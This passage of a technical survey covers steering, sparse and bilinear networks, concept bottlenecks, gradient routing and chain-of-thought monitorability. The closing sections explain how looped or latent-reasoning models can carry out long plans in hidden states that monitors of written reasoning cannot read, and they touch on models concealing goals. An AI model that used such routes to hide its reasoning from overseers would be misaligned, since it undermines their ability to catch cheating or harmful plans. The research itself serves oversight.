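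Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. If half of the pairs differ by (1, 1) and half by (1, −1), the average is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from both, so adding it shifts every text's activations in a direction that matches none of the pairs. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. Seven ways of wording the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector that works needn't be the model's only direction for a behaviour.

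Bhattarai and Alhanai looked for a similar warning sign in six newer models, using 38 sets of questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

‖μ‖² / (variance of h⁺ + variance of h⁻),

where each variance is summed over all dimensions. If the two averages are 2 apart and each variance is 4, the ratio is 4/8 = 0.5. Across models, layers and question sets, its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation. An engineer can calculate it from the training activations before trying the vector.

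The same researchers built artificial activations from known overlapping directions so they could compare μ with the true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the two matched, but −0.01 with the largest overlap between directions. Superposition may therefore matter less than whether the examples isolate the right direction. But the results from real models are only correlations, and Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't check whether steering made free-form text less fluent.

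### Controllability

Control theorists ask which states or outputs some sequence of inputs can produce. In the linear system hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, starting from zero, two inputs lead to

h₂ = ABx₁ + Bx₂.

The reachable states are therefore combinations of the columns of B and AB. Further steps add more columns, so a system with n state variables is controllable only if [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n.

Suppose a single input feeds two state variables equally, so B = (1, 1), and both variables start at zero. If both halve at every step, AB = (0.5, 0.5). The matrix [B, AB] then has rank 1, and no input can make the two variables differ. If the second variable instead shrinks to a fifth of its value at every step, AB = (0.5, 0.2) and the rank is 2. An input of 3.33 followed by −0.67 then produces the state (1, 0).

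The rank doesn't measure how large the inputs must be. If the two variables are multiplied by 0.5 and 0.49 at each step, the rank is still 2, but reaching (1, 0) in two steps takes inputs of 100 and −49. An engineer may care only about an output y = Ch. Inputs can produce any value of y if the rows of [CB, CAB, …, CAⁿ⁻¹B] are linearly independent. In the system whose variables both halve, inputs can set the sum of the variables to any value, even though they can't make the variables differ.

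This rank condition doesn't apply to a whole transformer, which is nonlinear and receives tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava and colleagues adapted the idea by treating a short prompt placed before a text as the control input and the next token as the output. They searched for prompts of up to ten tokens for Falcon-7B, Llama-7B and Falcon-40B. For passages from Wikipedia, they could make the true next token the model's top prediction more than 97% of the time. At least 85% of the time, they could do the same for the 75 tokens the model had originally ranked most likely. Some prompts made a very unlikely token the top prediction.

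Reachability of this kind doesn't give a developer safe control. If a short prompt can produce almost any token, an attacker can use such a prompt too. Safety requires showing that no permitted input leads to a harmful output, and failing to find such an input doesn't prove that none exists. Controlling one token also doesn't determine the rest of the reply.

### What recurrence changes

In a looped model, a push added on one pass goes through the same layers again on the next. A linear illustration shows why the timing matters. Suppose that each pass multiplies the state by 0.48, the spectral radius that Blayney and colleagues measured for one matrix in a retrofitted Llama. A push made once shrinks to 0.48⁵, or about 2.5% of its original size, after five passes. If the engineer repeats the push on every pass, the total approaches

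1 + 0.48 + 0.48² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 1.92

times the size of one push.

Attention and the feedforward sublayers also affect the decay, so the factor for a full pass may be quite different. With a factor of 0.96, a single push would keep 82% of its size after five passes, and a push repeated on every pass would build up toward 25 times the size of a single one. If the loop carried the state over unchanged, repeated pushes would add up without limit, and a strength that worked for 4 passes could be far too great for 16.

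A single push can still have a lasting effect in a nonlinear loop if it moves the state far enough towards another fixed point. Suppose the earlier one-number network F(x) = tanh(2x) has settled at 0.96. A push of −0.5 fades, but a push of −1 moves the state just below zero, and the network settles at −0.96.

### Redirecting a frozen loop

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested whether changing the state could make the same frozen layers perform a different step. They trained small models that loop two layers six or eight times. Each input lists the links between ten nodes and gives a starting node, and the model must output the node reached after a given number of hops. They scored only the final answer during training, as Sesodia and colleagues did with the ring task.

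Progress per pass varied between models and sometimes within one. Wu, Hu and Zhang read out a prediction after each pass on eight-hop questions. One eight-pass model moved mainly one node at a time, while another moved mainly two and then stayed at the answer. A six-pass model advanced by 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 nodes on its second to sixth passes. These numbers are based on the most common prediction across many examples, so they don't capture every step within a pass.

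The researchers then froze this six-pass model and trained a linear map J to alter its state before an extra pass:

hₜ₊₁ = F(J(hₜ)),

where F is the frozen pair of layers. J changes each token's vector separately, so it can't look up a link itself. One version of J learned to make the extra pass move one hop beyond the eight-hop answer, and another learned to make it move two hops.

On new graphs, the unsteered model moved one hop on 48.2% of the examples. The one-hop map raised this to 99.6%, and the two-hop map reached 98.2% accuracy. The same weights could therefore move either one hop or two, depending on the state they received.

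Control weakened when the researchers reused a map on states it had helped to produce. The one-hop map was right 93.6% of the time on its second use but only 56.3% on its third. If each use had been independent and kept the map's original accuracy, three in a row would have succeeded about 98.8% of the time. The states had probably moved away from those used to train J. By the eighth use, random mixtures of the two maps scored 10.1%, about the same as guessing among ten nodes.

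Results also differed between models with the same design. Wu, Hu and Zhang trained five six-pass models from different random starting weights and applied each map twice in a row. The scores follow the progress that each model had made without steering:

| Model | Nodes advanced on passes 2 to 6, unsteered | One-hop map used twice | Two-hop map used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 93.6% | 68.0% |
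| Three others | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 18–23% | 85–98% |
| Fifth model | Irregular | 83.2% | 28.8% |

Models that had learned to move two nodes at a time were much easier to steer in steps of two. The main model's results for repeated one-hop steps are the best of the five.

Training a map for repeated use extends its range but doesn't remove the limit. In another experiment, a model had learned to follow chains of one to three relations between 64 entities. A map trained on chains of 4 to 16 relations raised the model's accuracy on those lengths from 2.5% to 99.9%. Accuracy fell to 42.9% on chains of 17 to 24 relations and to 1.7%, no better than guessing, on chains of 25 to 32.

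### Testing the role of attention

Wu, Hu and Zhang used activation patching to change a head's attention pattern, which determines the positions it reads from, without changing the values at those positions. Suppose the model is at node C in run 1, and the input contains C→D. In run 2 it is at A, and the input contains A→B and C→E. If the researchers copy only the attention pattern from run 1 into run 2, the model should read C's link in run 2 and answer E. If they copy the head's whole output, it should answer D.

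The models mostly did so. Copying patterns gave E in 77.8% of cases, and copying outputs gave D in 80.9%. These figures are averages over three models, which the researchers chose because their unsteered predictions advanced by both one and two nodes.

The researchers then copied attention patterns between runs steered by the two maps. Copying patterns from two-hop runs into one-hop runs raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying patterns from one-hop runs into two-hop runs raised the share of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. Attention patterns therefore account for much of the effect of J, but not all of it. Copying steered patterns into unsteered runs raised one-hop accuracy only from 39.2% to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% under full steering.

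A similar test used Ouro-2.6B, with sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" in place of links. The researchers first fine-tuned the model to follow one to four transfers in four passes, then froze it and trained a larger map, with about 4.2 million parameters, on one to eight transfers. On 256 eight-transfer questions, the model answered none correctly without the map and 251 with it. When the researchers copied the last-pass attention patterns of just 16 heads from steered runs into unsteered ones, the model answered 248 correctly. It answered none correctly when they copied only the values, or patterns from an earlier pass.

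The evidence that steering works by redirecting attention is stronger here than in the small models. However, it comes from one fine-tuned model and one map, and the map's training data included eight-transfer questions. Ouro's fine-tuning data may also have included some of the test graphs.

### Dependence on what the network has learned

Wu, Hu and Zhang argue that J selects among computations the network has already learned. To test this, they trained five pairs of eight-pass models from identical starting weights. Within each pair, one model was trained only on its final answer, and the other was also trained to give the correct node after every pass. They then trained the same kind of map for both models.

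| Training | One-hop accuracy with J | Two-hop accuracy with J |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Every pass | 100% | 13.2% |

Training on every pass made one-hop steps easy to steer and two-hop steps hard. Supervising intermediate steps can therefore make a loop more predictable but leave developers fewer ways to redirect it. The experiment covers only one family of maps, so another kind of edit might still produce the two-hop steps.

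Steering can still produce answers that a network couldn't reach before, by repeating a step it has learned. Wu, Hu and Zhang adapted Qwen3-8B to run its full stack of layers four times on tasks such as repeated doubling, then trained a map for up to eight runs. On requests for five to eight steps, alternating the map with the frozen layers after the fourth run gave 89.7% accuracy. Continuing with only the layers gave 28.6%. Continuing with only the map gave 31.3%, so the map wasn't computing the answers by itself.

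### Editing latent reasoning

Models such as Coconut and CODI feed hidden-state vectors back into the network instead of writing out reasoning steps, and these vectors can also be edited. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, edited them in models with up to 8 billion parameters, each using six vectors per question. Turning an early vector towards one that supported the correct answer changed the model's answer in 21.5% of cases. Moving a vector a small step along the gradient of the correct answer's likelihood changed the model's answer in 24.1% of cases and multiplied the correct answer's probability by about 2.8.

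Removing all six vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, so the models often gave the same answer without them, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe had found on logic problems. Keeping the first vector lowered the share of changed answers only to 8.7%, which is weak support for the paper's claim that the early vectors are critical. An edit can also affect an answer by adding information that the original vector never contained, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the model relied on that vector.

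Chang and colleagues then edited internal states to try to improve accuracy without changing any weights. One method trained a linear map from latent vectors to the hidden states of written reasoning steps, then moved the latent vectors towards the map's predictions. Other methods edited an early vector, moved states towards the vectors of likely tokens, or used a learned measure of progress towards the answer to guide the edits. All of them improved scores on mathematics and common-sense questions, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B with Coconut rose from 50.4% to 52.2%.

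These gains are hard to judge because the paper gives no error bars. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so 1.8 points is about 24 problems. The paper describes a separate validation set, but the scores it reports from choosing the strength of each edit are identical to its test scores. If the researchers tuned the edits on the test problems, the reported gains are probably too high.

These edits also require someone to specify a target. The gradient step requires the correct answer or a substitute for it, and the linear map must be trained on written reasoning. Wu, Hu and Zhang could calculate the right node for every training graph. An engineer who builds a steering vector needs examples with and without the behaviour. To steer a model away from concealing a goal, developers would first need texts in which they know the model is concealing one.

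## Restricting weights and structure during training

The methods described so far start from a network that has already been trained. A developer who controls the training can limit the connections the network forms, so that an analyst has less to work out afterwards.

### Weights held at zero

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which each neuron has only a few connections. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons, which discourages superposition.

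After each training step, the procedure ranks the weights in each matrix by absolute size, keeps a set number of the largest and changes the rest to zero. If it keeps two of the four weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. The zeroed weights still receive corrections on the next step. If a correction moves the third weight from 0 to 0.6, the procedure keeps that weight and zeroes the −0.5 instead. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the number kept falls gradually, usually over the first half of the run. At many points in the network, the models also keep only the largest quarter of their activations.

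Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node a trainable switch. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one place where a sublayer reads from or writes to a single entry of the residual stream. When a switch is off, the node stays at its average value over the training text. Gradient descent then sets the switches to minimise

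task loss + c · (number of nodes switched on),

where c determines how strongly the search favours small circuits. They usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct token.

At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with similar pretraining loss. Each circuit was sufficient to reach the target loss when the researchers held every other node at its average. To test whether the circuit was also necessary, they held only its nodes at their averages, which severely damaged performance on the task.

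For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but raises the pretraining loss. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and a lower loss. Training on more text improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that a processor's dedicated matrix units work on solid blocks of numbers, so they waste most of their operations on zeros when a matrix's few nonzero entries are scattered. Nvidia's H100 processor performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its matrix units and about 60 trillion elsewhere.

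### Two circuits

One task requires the model to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues found a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. An early feedforward sublayer computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where its sign leads the model to favour the matching closing mark.

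The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges in total, so an analyst might find the nine relevant ones without knowing the task in advance. Finding the relevant edges would be much harder in a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified description have another 1,217.

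The bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes by the model, which is stronger evidence than the circuit's size. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did, even with no nodes removed. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also make it close a flat list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

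Gao and colleagues studied circuits hand-picked for their apparent simplicity, and each one took a researcher about a day. Only some of the nodes had a single meaning across all the training text.

### What pruning can invent

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the earlier finding of smaller circuits, but also showed that pruning can find a circuit for a task the model doesn't perform. In one such task, the correct word after "when rita went to the woods," was "when", or "is" if the name was a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, where the correct words were "she" and "he".

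Pruning can make a model give a nonsense answer that the full model never would, because removing a node changes the output as much as keeping one does. Suppose one node raises the nonsense answer's score by 3 and twenty others lower it by 4 in total. Switching off the twenty makes the model give that answer.

Other circuits gave the right answers but used a different mechanism from the full model's. In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name in the sentence. In the pruned model, that head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked because it had kept only channels that were nearly inactive except at names. In another task, the full model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned it 100 times using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits instead chose the opposite of the second name's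 gender, so they failed on sentences in which both names had the same gender, which the full model got right 81% of the time.

Normalisation also helps pruned circuits succeed because, as in an ordinary ablation, it enlarges the contributions that remain after pruning removes others. When Drori fixed the scale factors at their full-model values, the circuits needed many more nodes, but they generalised better in only one of the two models tested.

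Drori set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. One commenter on the post reports that averages generally gave smaller circuits in their own experiments. Another suggests a stricter test in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch back on, so that a circuit can't depend on a convenient set of deletions.

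These results concern the pruning method, so they weaken the 16-fold figure, which counts edges in circuits found by pruning. They don't show that sparse training fails to simplify a model. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass stricter tests of faithfulness. The quote and bracket circuits are better supported, because the researchers checked their parts by patching, and the bracket circuit predicted errors in the full model.

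### Explaining single weights

An analyst can ask when each weight matters instead of choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automated this for weights in feedforward sublayers. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python rules to describe those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

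They scored each rule by removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it either only where the rule applied or only where it didn't. For example, the model's loss might be 2.340 normally and 2.350 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.341, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.3485, that recovers 15%. The score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.15, which is 0.85. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

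A rule can happen to fit the text it was written from, so they also tested each rule on new text. The strictest test required a reliably high average over ten further samples.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
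| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights only. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Most single weights in dense models have effects too small to measure easily, which might explain some of the gap, but the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. The ranking is more informative than the absolute rates, because changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the rates by as much as 30 percentage points.

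In Gao and colleagues' model, the method finds separate rules for the nine input weights of a neuron that responds to numbers, including rules for numbers with one, two and three digits. But a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rules also use only nearby tokens, so the method would miss a weight that matters only inside an open string. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but they count parameters that are zero, which make up about 99% of Gao and colleagues' model.

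### Few active neurons

A developer can instead keep all the weights and limit how many neurons respond at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model with 8,192 neurons per layer on children's stories. For each token, only the eight most active neurons in a layer contribute to the output, so the feedforward output is a sum of eight known vectors.

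A language model was used to test how clear the neurons' roles were. It described each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new examples. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for these neurons, 66.7% for those in a dense model with the same number of neurons, and 60.5% for those in a smaller dense model with the same prediction loss. Guessing would give 50%.

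The smaller dense model had 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse model needed eight times as many to predict equally well. Across 35 models, the loss approximately followed

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons divided by the size of the residual stream and K is the number allowed to be active. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a path to larger interpretable models. They point to mixture-of-experts models, which already have very wide feedforward layers and use a small part of them for each token. However, those models switch on whole groups of neurons, and the neurons in them still have mixed meanings.

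Korznikov and colleagues also used the known vectors to check two other interpretability tools, a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder. They trained both on one layer and compared the learned directions with the known ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. Both had the correct number of features and the correct number active. The tools could do worse on an ordinary model, where nobody knows these numbers.

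### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck forces a prediction to pass through variables that people have named. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the design to grade arthritis in X-rays of the knee. One part of the network estimates concepts such as bone spurs, and a second part sees only those estimates:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct its value in ĉ and rerun f to get a new grade. Changing a probe's readout doesn't affect the network's output, because the network never uses the readout. The drawback of using ĉ is that somebody has to choose the concepts and label them in the training data. If the list omits something important, the network must either do without it or encode it in the values of the listed concepts.

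Leakage occurs when concept values carry information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent. Suppose the severity of the disease also depends on age, which isn't on the list of concepts. The network could output 0.9 for a bone spur in an older patient and 0.8 for one in a younger patient. A doctor would read both values as "spur present", but f can learn to infer age from the difference. If the doctor then corrects 0.8 to 1, the edit may also change the age that f infers. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 prevents this form of leakage but also removes genuine uncertainty. With many concepts, even rounded values can encode extra information if training allows the network to output wrong values for a few of them.

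The start-up Guide Labs applied the idea to a language model with eight billion parameters. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model splits its internal representation into about 33,000 concepts with human labels, about 100,000 it learned by itself, and a residual containing everything else. The company argues that taking a tangled representation apart after training leaves ambiguities that no method can fully resolve without strong assumptions.

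According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, concepts account for more than 84% of the contribution to output token scores, and removing the residual has little effect on several standard tests. In an example from *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs identified the concepts behind instructions for making explosives and changed the answer by suppressing those concepts, without changing any weights.

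The 84% figure includes the concepts that the model learned by itself, which people have to interpret after training, as they do with a sparse autoencoder's features. An average can also hide cases in which the residual decides the answer. If the concepts give one token a score of 5.0 and another 4.8, a residual that adds 0.5 to the second reverses the choice while supplying only a small part of the total.

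The company also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in text. As the comparison of steering methods showed, a direction can detect a concept very well and still have little effect on the output. A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* raises the related objection that training the model to match labelled concepts might teach it to produce the right labels while computing its answers in some other way. Suppressing a concept and checking whether the answer changes is the right kind of test, but a few examples chosen by the company can't settle the question. The post also describes the bottleneck as acting on the model's final hidden states. If so, the bottleneck can show which concepts favoured a token but not how the layers below computed those concepts.

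### Bilinear layers

Most feedforward sublayers are hard to analyse from their weights alone because the effect of one input depends on which neurons the others have switched on. A bilinear layer has no such switches. Each of its units takes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them:

zᵢ = (wᵢ · x)(vᵢ · x).

Many current language models already multiply two weighted sums in this way but first apply a nonlinear function to one of them. Removing that function makes the layer bilinear. The amount that the layer writes in any chosen output direction is then

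xᵀQx,

where Q is a symmetric matrix that an analyst can calculate from the weights without running a single input. Its eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … split the output into separate terms:

λ₁(q₁ · x)² + λ₂(q₂ · x)² + …

Take one unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), whose output is x₁x₂. For inputs of 0 or 1, it computes "x₁ and x₂". Its matrix has the eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so

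x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

The output rises when the inputs agree and falls when they differ. In a large layer, an analyst can sort the eigenvalues by size and study only the largest. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce and colleagues (2024) found that a few eigenvectors often explained most of an output in image classifiers and small language models. They also found that bilinear layers were competitive with ordinary ones.

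The restriction therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but it simplifies only one layer at a time. Each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial that the network computes, so two layers can produce terms with four inputs multiplied together, and ten layers can produce terms with 1,024. In a looped model that ran a core of four bilinear layers 16 times, the degree could reach 2⁶⁴, even without counting attention. Normalisation also rescales the input by a factor that depends on the text, so an analyst can't determine it from the weights alone. The analyst still has to find out which eigenvectors matter on real text and what they represent, and superposition can make a single eigenvector hard to name.

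### Gradient routing

Gradient routing controls where a network stores what it learns. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the correction for each example by a mask that the developer chooses. In the simplest version, the update is

θ ← θ − η · m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x),

where θ is the list of weights, η is the learning rate, ∇L(x) is the gradient for example x, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. If two weights have gradients of 0.4 and 0.3 and the mask is (1, 0), only the first weight changes.

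A developer who wants to be able to remove knowledge of virology could set aside some neurons, let texts about viruses update only those, and delete them after training. This avoids searching the trained network for the knowledge, a search that self-repair and backup components make unreliable. Cloud and colleagues used the method to make the two halves of a small image model's internal code represent different sets of digits. They also used it to remove chosen topics from language models and to separate the parts of a reinforcement learning agent responsible for different behaviours.

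Cloud and colleagues found that they could confine knowledge to the reserved neurons even when they labelled only part of the relevant data. Once these neurons represent viruses, they also respond to unlabelled texts about viruses, so learning the same thing elsewhere in the network reduces the training error less.

Deleting the neurons can still damage related abilities, such as general biology, and the rest of the network may have learned some of the facts from unlabelled text. A developer therefore has to test what remains after the deletion, ideally by checking whether training on a few examples restores the missing knowledge. The chosen region is also as hard to interpret as any other part of the network, so the developer knows where the knowledge is but not how the network uses it.

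### From sparse models to capable ones

Gao and colleagues say that weight-sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, so they don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still lists the original limits: training takes far more compute than usual, and interpretability is hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. How useful sparse models are for safety therefore depends on whether researchers can learn anything from them about the dense models people use.

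Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models directly by training a sparse model alongside an already trained four-layer dense one. They placed a "bridge" before each attention and feedforward sublayer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. Training penalises errors in both conversions. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Each of the eight sublayers could come from either model, giving 256 possible combinations, but training covers only hybrids with a single crossing.

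The researchers then used the sparse model to edit the dense one. They found a node in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and calculated how its value changes from a double mark to a single one. They converted this change with the decoder and added it to the dense model's activations, which steeply raised the probability of a single closing mark. A similar edit made the dense model treat a line ending in "return True" more like one ending in "while True", although the effect was weaker.

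These edits show that the bridge found directions that influence the dense model, but not that the dense model computes the type of quotation mark in the same way as the sparse one. An ordinary steering vector can also change an answer without explaining how the model reached it. The bracket error that both kinds of model make is better evidence of a shared mechanism, but it covers only one simple task. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, but this could be because some tokens are hard for any model.

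Gao and colleagues respond to the problem of scale by aiming for less than a complete explanation. They suggest building sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and looking for patterns in them that recur in larger dense models. They also propose training a bridged sparse model only on texts relevant to one important behaviour, such as deception. In a comment on leogao's forum announcement of the work (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would handle the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a couple of neurons and attention channels. Gao and colleagues concede that such circuits would be extremely large, that people might need automated tools to read them, and that some abilities may have no simple description.

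It is also unclear how much sparse training is needed just to find small circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the neurons of ordinary language models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. This would avoid training a special model. But to understand a circuit with few neurons, an analyst must also be able to explain the connections between them, and in dense models those connections include many small weights that mostly add interference. A post from Gao's side of the debate, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, argues that the advantage of weight sparsity is that it guarantees there are no such weights.

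## Measuring and limiting computation between readable steps

A developer who can't simplify a network's internals can still limit how much it computes before it has to write something down. A person or another model can monitor written reasoning for signs of cheating or a harmful plan, but how much they can catch depends partly on how much reasoning the model can do between tokens.

### Why a transformer has to write things down

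The argument for monitoring text starts from the fact that a plain transformer has a fixed number of layers. One pass through these layers does many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence, where each needs the result of the one before.

The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* points out that a transformer can send information from its upper layers back to its lower ones only through the visible tokens, so it can't run more dependent steps in a row than its layers allow without writing. In a 60-layer model, a result from layer 40 has at most 20 layers of processing left, whichever later token uses it, unless the model writes the result out.

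The argument also assumes that dangerous tasks need long sequences of steps. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices with uncertain outcomes. Computers can solve this problem reasonably fast, but most theorists believe no method can solve it in a few steps, no matter how much of the work runs in parallel.

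Finally, the text has to mean what it appears to mean. Models first learn to write by predicting human text, which favors using words as people do. Later training that rewards correct answers can weaken this tendency.

If all of this holds, a model with a long plan must write down some of its intermediate steps in words a monitor can follow. Recurrence weakens this argument because a looped transformer does more work in sequence before each token, and a model that feeds its hidden state back in can continue a calculation across tokens without putting it into words. Such a model may still write an honest account of its reasoning, but it no longer has to write down intermediate steps to carry out a long plan.

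### Counting steps in a circuit

The number of layers is a crude measure of sequential work because developers can disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah instead use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. They represent a network as a circuit of gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

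A gate can add only two numbers, so adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂n⌉ rounds, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For example, eight numbers become four sums, then two, then one.

The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. Neurons in the same layer compute in parallel, so only one neuron per layer counts towards the number of serial steps.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
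|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. A cleverer circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps, so the formal definition uses the shallowest circuit:

depth(f) = the smallest longest path among all circuits of acceptable size that compute f.

The size limit is polynomial in the number of parameters in the network. Without it, a lookup table with the answer to every possible input would make almost any network look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, so published depths are upper bounds based on circuits that researchers can write down.

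Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between points that an analyst has marked as readable. If the analyst marks every written token in an ordinary language model as readable, a 10,000-token answer has no more opaque serial depth than its last token alone.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

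| Model | Bound | At maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the bound for the largest model. The researchers also released a program that calculates bounds from a model's code in seconds. Its figures for these models are 27 to 29% higher because it misses some shortcuts, such as adding a bias in the same rounds as the other terms of a sum.

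The growth rates differ much more between designs. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D the number of entries in an activation, and K the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network over the sequence | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with latent reasoning | K · L(log T + log D) |
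| Model with unreadable long-term memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

In a recurrent network, an unreadable path can move up a layer or across to the next token, so with 60 layers and 1,000 tokens it has at most 1,060 steps. In a latent reasoning model, which feeds its final hidden state back in as input, the path returns to the bottom layer after each run, so 1,000 runs cross 60,000 layers. The 60,000-layer bound assumes that nobody can read the hidden states, but sometimes they can be read, as when arithmetic was decoded from Coconut's states.

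### NLS depth

All these figures depend on what the analyst counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their measure, NLS depth, counts a point in the computation as readable only if it meets these conditions:

- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
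- The model can output only tokens whose meanings come from that pre-training, apart from a few with known functions, such as a token that ends the text.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats those tokens as another kind of data.

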